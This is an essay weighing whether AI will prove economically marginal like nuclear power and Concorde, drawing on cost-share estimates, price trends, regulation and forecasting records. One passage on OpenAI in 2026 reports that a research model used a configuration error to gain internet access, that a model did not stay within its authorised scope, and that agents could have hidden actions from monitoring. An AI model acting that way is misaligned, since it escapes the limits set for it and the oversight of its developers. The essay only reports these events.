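Total output does not include the largest benefit of replacing coal, which is fewer deaths from air pollution. AI Impacts estimates that the same switch would avoid about 20,000 early deaths and 30 billion dollars in climate damage a year. American agencies value a life saved at roughly 10 million dollars when they assess safety rules, so preventing those deaths would be worth 200 billion dollars a year, more than twelve times the saving on electricity. The death rate used here is probably too high for coal plants with modern filters. Even if the true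 rate is a quarter as high, cleaner air would have been a better argument for American reactors than cheaper power.

Italy provides a rough check on these magnitudes. A pro-nuclear government elected in 2008 said that abandoning reactors had cost the country more than 50 billion euros, which AI Impacts converts to about 1.8 billion a year. That is only about 0.1% of Italian output, even though the government had a strong incentive to choose a high figure.

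### Faster flights

A supersonic airliner saves time and raises the fare, so the cost-share rule needs a small adjustment. A flight's cost to a passenger is the fare plus the value of the hours it takes. Suppose people make 400 million long-haul journeys a year, each lasting eight hours at a fare of 600 dollars, and value their time at 30 dollars an hour on average. These are round, illustrative numbers, roughly on the scale of 2019.

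Each journey then costs 840 dollars including the value of the traveller's time, and all of them together cost 336 billion dollars, or about 0.4% of a world output of 88 trillion. Halving the flight time at the same fare would save 120 dollars a journey, or 14% of the cost, for a total gain of about 0.05% of world output. Free and instantaneous flights would be worth only 0.4%. Much of either gain would be leisure time, which does not appear in output statistics.

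The assumption of equal fares is far too favourable to supersonic aircraft. If fuel accounts for a quarter of the fare and a supersonic aircraft burns three times as much per passenger, the top of Pan Am's estimate for Concorde, the fare rises by 300 dollars. Only passengers who value an hour at more than 75 dollars would then choose to fly supersonic. If one passenger in twenty values an hour at 150 dollars, those passengers gain 300 dollars a journey after paying the higher fare, for a total of 6 billion dollars a year, or 0.007% of world output.

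Concorde carried 83,000 passengers a year and saved each of them about three hours, or some 250,000 hours in total. Even at 1,000 dollars an hour, that time would have been worth 250 million dollars a year, before subtracting the extra cost of the tickets.

### Where the rule fails

The cost-share rule holds only for small changes. In the United States, Walmart and the whole electricity industry have about the same sales, so under the rule a large loss of productivity in either should do equal damage. Baqaee and Farhi argue that losing electricity would be much worse, because customers can shop at other stores but factories can't run without power.

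When an essential input becomes scarce, its price rises sharply and it takes a larger share of spending, so each further loss of it reduces output more than the last. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, accounting for oil's rising share of spending raises the estimated loss from 0.23% of world output under the simple rule to 0.61%.

The same logic applies in reverse to improvements. If power becomes cheap and people don't want much more of it, its share of spending shrinks, and each further cut in cost is worth less. Growth then depends more on industries that have not improved. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that such bottlenecks reduced American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

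Because of this asymmetry, much cheaper electricity would not necessarily transform modern life, even though modern life would collapse without electricity. Labour and water are indispensable too, as Econbrowser points out, and the useful question is what a little more or a little less would change. Getting the same power supply at half the price would be a modest benefit, far smaller than the harm of losing it.

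New uses are a more serious problem for the cost-share rule. In the late nineteenth century, a typical factory had one steam engine, which drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. The first owners to buy electric motors often just replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved a little fuel and maintenance. Power was only a few percent of most manufacturers' costs, so in 1900 the rule would have predicted a tiny gain.

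The larger gain came over the next few decades, as manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, place machines in the order of the work instead of around the shafts, and run one machine without turning all the others. Earlier spending on power did not reflect any of these gains, so the rule could not have counted them.

Reactors did not give factories a new way to use electricity, because factories already had electric motors. Only a very large fall in the price of electricity could have led to new uses, and no country's reactors produced one.

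Supersonic flight is a less clear case, because its speed was new and might have changed how people travel. A banker could fly from London to New York for a meeting and be back the same day. British Airways sold such trips for more than two decades, but too few people wanted them at the fares it charged to fill more than a handful of aircraft. Nobody has tested demand at much lower fares.

The theorem behind the rule also assumes an efficient economy, in which prices reflect true costs, but coal prices left out the damage from smoke. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* states a further condition, that no other technology can supply the same good at the same price. Coal and gas often could, so the right figure for nuclear power is the gap between its cost and theirs, which the 16 billion dollars measures. Total nuclear sales would be far too large.

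### Two famous failures are not a base rate

Writers choose nuclear power and Concorde, like Smil's other cases, because they disappointed people. Suppose forecasters heralded 200 technologies in the twentieth century. If 5% of them arrived and stayed marginal, an author would have 10 to choose from, and if 60% did, the author would have 120. Either way, the author could easily find two examples, so a reader can't infer the rate from them.

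A usable base rate for technologies that stay marginal would need a list drawn up before the results were known, a date for judging the technologies, and a threshold for "marginal". No study with such a count has come to light, but *MIT Technology Review*'s annual lists could provide the raw material. The magazine has named ten breakthrough technologies every year for 25 years, or about 250 in all. MIT DUSP's *Flipping Flops*, a notice from the university's planning department, introduces a January 2026 article that looks back over these lists. The notice reports that some of the technologies changed the world and others failed, but gives no numbers. Even a full count would cover only technologies that editors thought were close to success.

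*What's Behind Technological Hype?*, a 2019 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that the National Science Foundation forecast in 2001 that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. When the essay appeared, the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most heralded nanotechnology products, was still far below $5 billion.

The same essay shows how much a count would depend on who sorted the technologies and when. It lists nuclear power with transistors and lasers as an example of the science-based technologies that industry once put into practice, while Smil puts fission among the inventions that failed to dominate. The essay also treats solar cells as a case of inflated expectations. They supplied less than 3% of the world's electricity in 2019, but in 2025 they generated about as much as all the world's reactors.

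## Two arguments that AI will follow the same path

Two famous disappointments can't show how often technologies disappoint, so anyone who uses them to predict the future of AI has to explain why the same thing would happen again. One argument, based on Concorde, is that users stop paying for better performance once a cheaper product meets their needs. Another, based on nuclear power, is that regulations will keep tightening until AI is too expensive to develop, as arguably happened with American reactors.

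### Cegłowski's Boeing engineer

Maciej Cegłowski applied the Concorde argument to computing in *Web Design* (2014), a talk to designers in Washington published on Idle Words. He asked them to imagine a Boeing engineer in 1965 who had watched airliners get faster all his life. The Junkers G-24 of the 1920s flew at 170 kilometres per hour, the DC-3 of the 1930s at 333, the Stratocruiser of the 1940s at 480 and the 707 of the 1950s at nearly 1,000. Pan Am had a waiting list of more than 90,000 names for flights to the Moon.

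Airliner speeds had grown about sixfold in some thirty years, doubling roughly every twelve. After another 55 years at that rate, airliners would have flown at about 24,000 kilometres per hour, not far below the speed of a satellite in low orbit. But Boeing's most advanced airliner in 2014, the 787, flew slightly slower than the 707.

Cegłowski blamed the rising cost of each gain in speed and side effects such as the sonic boom. He also thought ordinary jets were good enough, because very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. Concorde's sales record supports him on cost and demand.

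He thought computing had reached the same point. Processors had become faster for decades until about 2005, when Intel abandoned a 7-gigahertz chip that produced 150 watts of heat. Buyers then moved to laptops and phones, which were less powerful than desktops but easier to carry. He predicted that the Internet of 2060 would look recognisably the same as the Internet of 2014.

It is too early to judge that prediction, and people still use web pages and email much as they did then. His view of AI in the same talk now looks wrong. He said that anyone doing serious work in the field would call progress "slow and linear", and that the state of the art was a simulation of a worm with 302 neurons. Six years later OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a language model, and programmers now use its successors to write software.

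He also said the industry was turning away from very high performance because most people did not need it. That was reasonable for phones, but language models later created demand for computing power that hardly anyone needed in 2014, and American towns now vote on whether to allow the data centres that supply it. What is good enough depends on what people want to do, so the argument is weakest when new uses are still appearing. The cost-share rule had the same weakness when applied to electric motors.

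### Raffel's question

In July, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) revived the airliner parable in *When will language models be good enough?*, while conceding that Cegłowski's talk "does not entirely stand the test of time". His argument is more cautious. He accepts that models could become superhuman at most computer tasks if developers keep training them with more computing power, but he asks when the improvement will stop being worth the cost.

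Raffel says training costs are growing about fivefold a year, and cites leaked documents that suggest OpenAI spends roughly 10 billion dollars on training. He doubts that most users need the capabilities this spending produces, since a model that can settle open mathematical conjectures is no better at supplying a taco recipe. He also retells a story from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Claude Fable, an expensive Anthropic model, to fix a small fault in a user interface. The model built a system for running the app and taking screenshots, and fixed the fault by changing two lines.

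Small models that run on ordinary home computers are becoming nearly as useful as the best models of late 2025, at least for programming. Raffel suspects that a good-enough model could be much smaller than today's largest, and suggests that researchers focus on shrinking models instead of scaling them up.

His weakest point is his claim that, for some tasks, better models mainly buy users "the ability to be lazy". Willison could have given a weaker model the right tools, but he would have had to choose them and set them up himself. Sparing people that effort is a large part of what software is for. Concorde also saved its customers time, but it failed because saving that time cost too much. The question for language models is therefore whether the effort they save is worth what users pay.

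### Frontier costs and the price of a fixed level

Raffel takes his figure of fivefold annual growth from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the institute's cost modelling, which gives lower figures. The cost of hardware and energy for the final training run of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016 and 3.5 each year since 2020. Over five years, these rates would multiply the cost by about 80 and 525, while Raffel's would multiply it by 3,125. His figure may describe the growth in computing power, which has outpaced spending because chips have become cheaper. Even if costs grew 3.5 times a year, a single large run would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

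Running the newest models has also become more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. The price of running frontier models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning before answering. Over the same period, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

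Epoch AI found that prices fell even faster. The price of matching GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across its six benchmarks, the rate ranged from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 per year, but Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

| Measure | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of a frontier model's final training run, since 2020 | up 3.5 times |
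| Price of running frontier models on benchmarks | up 3 to 18 times |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score, Gundlach and colleagues | down 5 to 10 times |
| Price of GPT-4's level on science questions, Epoch AI | down 40 times |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | down about 2.8 times (halves every eight months) |

The best AI performance can be very expensive at first and then become cheap, which weakens the comparison with Concorde. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% at 26 dollars a puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). It reached 87.5% by making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, which cost 4,560 dollars a puzzle, or 175 times as much. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview later scored 84.7% at 17 cents a puzzle, about 27,000 times less than o3's more expensive run. Paying a person to solve a puzzle costs 30 to 60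 cents.

The survey found that each tenfold increase in cost raised scores by about 15 percentage points, and described a perfect score as economically prohibitive. By that rule, starting from o3's best result, a perfect score would cost about $31,000 a puzzle. But another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 98% at 52 cents a puzzle, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The rule described the cost of improvement at one moment, and newer models have since lowered the cost of reaching a given score.

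The price of a given level of AI performance falls sharply from one year to the next, so customers who refuse to pay frontier prices still get most of the benefit a little later. Supersonic flight did not improve in this way. Air France and British Airways were flying the same fuel-hungry aircraft in 2003 as in 1976.

Returns do diminish at any given moment, as Cegłowski and Raffel say. On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a 150-question test of reasoning about analogue circuits, a score of about 88% cost under 3 dollars for the whole set and a score of about 95% cost 8 dollars. The last 3.5 points to the top score cost another 20 dollars. But these sums are small, and nearly two thirds of the questions now cost about a cent each to answer reliably.

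Suppose that developers decided further growth in training budgets was not worth the money. Spending has grown 3.5 times a year, while better methods have cut the computing power needed for a fixed level by about 2.8 times a year. Together they have multiplied effective training resources by about 10 times a year. If progress depends on the logarithm of those resources, as developers generally assume, then holding spending flat would leave

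ln 2.8 ÷ ln (3.5 × 2.8) ≈ 0.45,

or a little under half the present rate of progress. Cheaper chips would raise that figure. But researchers find better methods partly by running costly experiments, so flat budgets would slow that work too, and the true figure could be lower. AI would then slow down where the speed of airliners stopped rising altogether.

### Are buyers staying with older models?

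Airlines kept buying 747s for decades. If language models followed that pattern, customers would stick with a model they liked and ignore its successors, but language model prices give them little reason to.

Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, the flagship released eleven weeks earlier. Luna costs 1 dollar per million tokens of input and 6 dollars per million of output, a fifth of the flagship's prices. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 9 of the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both models and lower on the other 14. A customer who was content with GPT-5.5 could therefore switch to Luna and get close to the same performance for much less money.

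*From BERT to Frontier Agents* also found that customers no longer had a reason to buy OpenAI's mid-priced model, Terra. For every setting of Terra, some setting of Luna or of the top model, Sol, was better at no extra cost or as good for less. This suggests that some customers want adequate work cheaply and others want the best available, and Concorde never had enough customers of the second kind.

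*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) gives some idea of when paying more for a model makes sense. It compared frontier models with others on multi-step tasks, grouped by how often the models failed. The frontier models had the largest advantage on tasks of medium difficulty. They had little advantage on the easiest tasks, which the other models could also do, or on the hardest, which nearly all the models failed. The other models cost a third to half as much per attempt, a difference of at most 37 cents.

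The test of whether a Concorde ticket was worth buying also works here. Divide the extra cost by what it buys:

*extra cost per attempt ÷ extra chance of success* = cost of each additional success.

If a frontier model costs 37 cents more per task than a cheaper model and succeeds 10 percentage points more often, each extra success costs $3.70. A programmer paid $60 an hour earns that in less than four minutes. If the gain is only one percentage point, each extra success costs $37, and the cheaper model is often the better choice. Concorde's passengers had to value an hour at about seven times the average American wage, so the extra cost of a frontier model is much easier to justify on tasks where it helps. Benchmark tasks are small, though, and a long project may cost hundreds of times as much.

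The good-enough argument is a bigger problem for the companies that train the models. If a training run costs a billion dollars and a much cheaper model nearly matches the result eleven weeks later, the developer must earn about 91 million dollars a week above running costs to recover the money by then. A developer that doesn't earn that much might stop building larger models even though its customers would welcome them. Raffel's argument is strongest as a claim about who can pay for the next model.

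Prices and benchmarks are only indirect evidence of what people buy. They suggest that customers have good reasons to leave older models, but that many will probably switch to newer, cheap models rather than frontier ones.

### Altman's "too cheap to meter"

At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, borrowed Lewis Strauss's phrase when he said the industry looked "about to deliver on 'intelligence too cheap to meter'" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*). He claimed that the cost of "each unit of intelligence" had fallen more than tenfold a year for five years, which would be a total fall of at least 100,000-fold.

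He had been more exact in his essay *Three Observations* that February, writing that the cost of using *a given level* of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. This is plausible, since it matches the upper end of Gundlach and colleagues' range. He also gave an example in which the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over roughly sixteen months, that is more than 40-fold a year, far faster than his own rule, and the example compares two of his company's products.

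He also observed in the essay that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step in intelligence would then need about ten times the resources of the step before, which is Cegłowski's diminishing returns in mathematical form. The performance that has become cheaper is therefore performance that earlier models had already reached.

Cheaper tokens do not always make a job cheaper. *Razavi-Bench* looked at questions that models had answered with full credit both before 2026 and since July 2026. The typical cost of a full-credit answer fell only from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents, and it fell because cheaper models could now answer correctly. On any one question the cost had risen, because answers grew longer faster than tokens became cheaper. The electricity companies of 1954 similarly objected to Strauss that cheap fuel would not make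 the whole bill cheap.

At a BlackRock infrastructure summit in 2026, Altman called "too cheap to meter" an old phrase from the energy industry "that didn't quite work". He also said there that people would buy intelligence from his company "on a meter", like electricity or water, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. The two remarks are compatible if the price per unit is tiny and customers use an enormous number of units. Strauss's critics in the industry similarly wanted many more metered customers.

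### Heninger's ratchet

Jeffrey Heninger set out the nuclear argument in a 2023 essay for AI Impacts. In his account, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomical, while the rest of the economy kept growing. An American told in 1978 that the country would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have guessed a more dramatic cause, such as a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state.

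Heninger was answering people who thought that halting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, would end in disaster. Altman had written that people must either make AGI go well or wait for an asteroid to hit, and the blogger Scott Alexander expected a future without AI to be "short and grim". Others feared that only a worldwide police state could enforce a long pause. Heninger replied that existing institutions had stopped other technologies for about fifty years at a time. He thought the same outcome was plausible for AI but did not claim that it would happen by default.

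His other examples vary in quality. Opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Regulators have almost eliminated trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, although they could speed up vaccine development. These are good examples, because the research had obvious value. Cloning elite soldiers is a poor one, since it's unclear that anyone wanted to do it. Biological weapons are also a weak example, because the Soviet Union signed a treaty against them and went on developing them.

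Heninger expects a halt in one leading country to spread further than people assume. He argues that most innovation in an industry comes from a few cities, and that if regulation destroys one of these clusters, it usually does not reappear abroad. He notes that countries now building reactors still use types developed before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for example, follows an American one that ran in the 1960s. This is fair as a claim about invention, but China, France and South Korea built dozens of reactors after American orders stopped, so American rules did not prevent other countries from using existing technology.

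He thinks the AI industry's concentration makes it easier to regulate. At several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, and training a leading model takes so much hardware that governments can track it. He concedes that researchers can work remotely and that anyone can copy finished software. But countries can pursue people across borders, as the United States did when it tried Sam Bankman-Fried, who had moved his cryptocurrency business to the Bahamas.

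The difference in cost trends weakens the analogy. American reactors and coal plants cost about the same in 1967, so rules that raised the cost of reactors could make coal the cheaper choice. If new rules doubled the cost of using AI at a given level, a price that falls 5 to 10 times a year would make up the difference in about four or five months. Even a ninefold increase, which American reactors underwent over a decade, would take only about twelve to sixteen months to offset. A ratchet that works by raising costs is therefore unlikely to stall AI. To stall it, governments would have to cap or forbid something, such as the largest training runs, the chips or the data centers.

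### Arms control instead of reactors

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give the most direct reply to the nuclear argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They ask whether AI could raise economic growth about tenfold, to 30% a year or more, and consider regulation among the possible obstacles. They think AI regulation should resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear energy regulation. Governments coordinate on nuclear weapons, but imperfectly, and the weapons have still spread.

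They give several reasons:

- **Economic value.** AI that could replace most human labour would be worth far more than cheaper electricity, so governments would have strong reasons to permit it.
- **Military advantage.** A country that fell behind could face an overwhelming disadvantage against its rivals, which reactors never threatened.
- **Falling training costs.** Better methods and cheaper chips steadily reduce what it takes to train a model of a given ability. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible with very little energy and data.
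- **Enforcement.** As training becomes cheaper, a government would have to watch ever more people and machines to keep a ban in force.
- **History.** From the 1780s to the 1840s England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and England repealed the bans.

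Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, but they do not rule it out. They accept that the large physical footprint of AI training makes it easier to regulate, at least for a time, and that visible failures of AI systems could frighten people into action. They think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

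Their point about training costs applies to a bill now before Congress. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, an ability that takes ten times the threshold today would fall below it in a little over two years. The bill would then no longer cover some of the abilities it was meant to cover. AI Impacts answers that progress in methods would also slow sharply during a long pause, as money and talented people moved to other industries.

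The two sides are partly arguing about different things. England failed to stop others from copying machines that already existed, whereas Heninger is mainly concerned with stopping people from inventing new ones, which he thinks is much easier. The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides. They spread to about ten countries, but far more could have built them, and nobody has tested a larger bomb than the one the Soviet Union exploded in 1961. If AI regulation worked as well as the limits on nuclear weapons have, it might still hold back the most powerful systems for decades.

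The difference in incentives is a better argument for Erdil and Besiroglu, but it depends on AI being as valuable as they expect. Heninger observes that policymakers know only that people claim it will be, and promoters of other technologies have made similar promises.

### How the nuclear argument fared in 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it tightened security, barred internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environment. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release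 of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

These reactions resemble the first turn of a ratchet, since an incident led to new restrictions. But the company imposed them on itself and stopped training for less than a month, whereas American utilities went about three decades without starting a new reactor. AI companies also face much less outside scrutiny than the nuclear industry does. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and said they had not verified the company's repairs.

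State legislatures are adding AI rules quickly. The technology trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that CCIA had asked him to veto. Colorado, however, loosened its rules. Its governor signed a lighter replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A privacy group complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's change is evidence against a regulatory ratchet, in which rules only tighten, although one case does not show that loosening will be common.

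The federal government has mostly pushed against binding rules on AI. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat some of them as overridden. Neither is a statute, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A federal agency licensed every nuclear reactor. By contrast, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that no comprehensive federal law covers AI and that states are acting in its absence.

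That could change after the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. The law would then act as a ratchet, because states could add protections but not remove them.

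Some pending bills would do much more than add expense. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the scope and timing of any new law are uncertain because one party will control Congress and the other the White House.

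Controls on chip exports are the best evidence so far for the comparison with arms control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but enforcement has been patchy, as Lau and colleagues describe. In November the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. It also restricted trade with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of helping to supply such chips to China. England's customs officers had similar trouble stopping exports of spinning machinery.

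Local limits on data centres look more like the protests against individual reactors. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five communities there, including Granville and Hubbard, banned data centres outright, and four more banned those that use over 25 megawatts (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

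A 25-megawatt cap is a serious restriction. A company that wanted 5 gigawatts, the lower end of what AI developers are reportedly seeking by 2028, would need 200 sites of that size. But it could build larger sites in places without a cap. The National Law Review says that demand remains strong and that some of the limits last only 180 days. It predicts that the new rules will make existing data centres more valuable, because they will face less competition.

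The closest thing to a ratchet is a Kansas measure that bans "high-impact" data centres for ten years and can be lifted only by another public vote, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The ban applies to sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, so a developer could presumably avoid it by installing a cooling system that uses less.

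## Whether AI sceptics should argue non-arrival or marginality

Around 1998 the economist Eli Dourado, then a teenager, streamed a clip of a surfer over a dial-up modem and got about one frame per second. He concluded that online video would never work, but faster processors and connections soon proved him wrong. He has since pointed out that he would have been right if he had predicted only that online video would add little to economic growth.

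AI sceptics face the same choice between predicting non-arrival and predicting economic marginality. Many writers who seem to argue for marginality expect a transformation that takes decades, so that view has its own row in the table.

| Position | Prediction | What would refute it | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-arrival | Today's methods will not produce AI that can do most mental work | Such a system in regular service | Large sales of narrower tools |
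| Marginality | AI adds a percent or two to output over a decade | A clear break in national statistics on output or employment | New benchmark records |
| Slow transformation | AI changes much of the economy over several decades | The same change within a few years, or none after several decades | Small effects for the first ten years |

In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes watching two national statistics, growth in total output and the share of people in work. He expects AI to take decades to change either noticeably, as steam, electricity and personal computers did.

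### Non-arrival after the results of 2026

The strongest current case for non-arrival is that today's methods may not lead to human-level AI. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that human workers are valuable largely because they pick up small improvements as they work. Vox quotes his doubt that there is an easy way to add this ability to language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further and calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Neither Patel nor LeCun claims that human-level AI is impossible.

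Test results from 2026 weigh against less careful versions of this view. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March, the best AI score was 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

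Models can also complete longer tasks than before. METR measures the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, counted in hours of skilled human work. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, while GPT-4 had reached a few minutes in 2023. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short.

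These results don't settle Patel's objection. A benchmark gives a model a well-defined problem and a way to check the answer, while most jobs give people neither. It also doesn't show whether the model would get better at the job over six months. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

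Sceptics can still defend non-arrival, but they have to keep making concessions. Anyone who said in 2025 that a particular test was beyond AI has probably had to name a different one since.

### How the forecasters did

The most careful record of such predictions comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in those fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI later achieved.

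| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Better language models produced all four results, so the underestimates are closer to one large mistake than to four.

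The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. These misses resemble the old forecasts of nuclear capacity, because hydrogen and carbon capture, like nuclear power, depend on building expensive plants. AI's economic effect depends on software, where the forecasters were too cautious, and on buildings, machines and organisations, where they may again be too optimistic. But two climate questions are weak evidence for that pattern.

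Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over the tournament's 38 questions. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy had no visible link with forecasters' views on catastrophic risk, so the tournament can't show whether the worried or the unworried are right about that risk.

Later forecasts of AI progress were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. But the remaining errors were again underestimates. On Cybench, a test of computer hacking, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%.

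A sceptic should therefore be wary of predicting what AI will be unable to do. The record is much less informative about predictions of AI's economic effect, because none of these AI questions covered output or employment.

### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known case for marginality in a 2024 working paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. In Project Syndicate he contrasted his view with a Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI would raise world output by 7% in a decade. He applies the cost-share rule to the tasks that AI takes on and the average saving on them.

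1. AI could do or speed up about 20% of American work tasks. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI* traces this figure to a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania.
2. Only some of those tasks are worth handing to AI at current costs. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique, gives the share he used as 23%, which comes from a study of computer vision. That leaves 20% × 23% = 4.6% of the economy.
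3. His result implies an average saving of a little over 14% on those tasks.
4. The gain in productivity is then 4.6% × 14.3%, or about 0.66% over ten years.

He treats 0.66% as an upper limit. MIT's summary of the published version puts the rise in total output at 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, which is higher because it also counts the extra investment AI brings.

In an economy of 23.3 trillion dollars, 0.66% is about 154 billion dollars a year, nearly ten times what the United States would save by replacing its remaining coal power with reactors. It is small only compared with the claims of AI companies, or with an economy that usually grows by more than that in a year.

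The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. The 23% in step 2 depends on what AI costs, and the price of a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If every exposed task became worth handing over, the gain would be 20% × 14.3%, or 2.9%. If the average saving also doubled, it would be 5.7%. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replaced some of Acemoglu's inputs in this way and got 0.7 percentage points a year, while he got less than 0.1. Over ten years that is about 7%, as much as Goldman Sachs forecast.

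Even the 20% in step 1 depends partly on how exposure is defined. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two factors but counts a whole job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more broadly that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. Acemoglu answers that effects within ten years must come mostly from existing technology and improvements to it. That assumption is reasonable, given how long factories took to use electric motors well. But his figures for what AI can do come from 2023 and 2024, before most of the progress described above. His case for marginality therefore depends on a mild form of non-arrival, in which AI in the early 2030s is a cheaper and better version of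 the chatbots of 2023.

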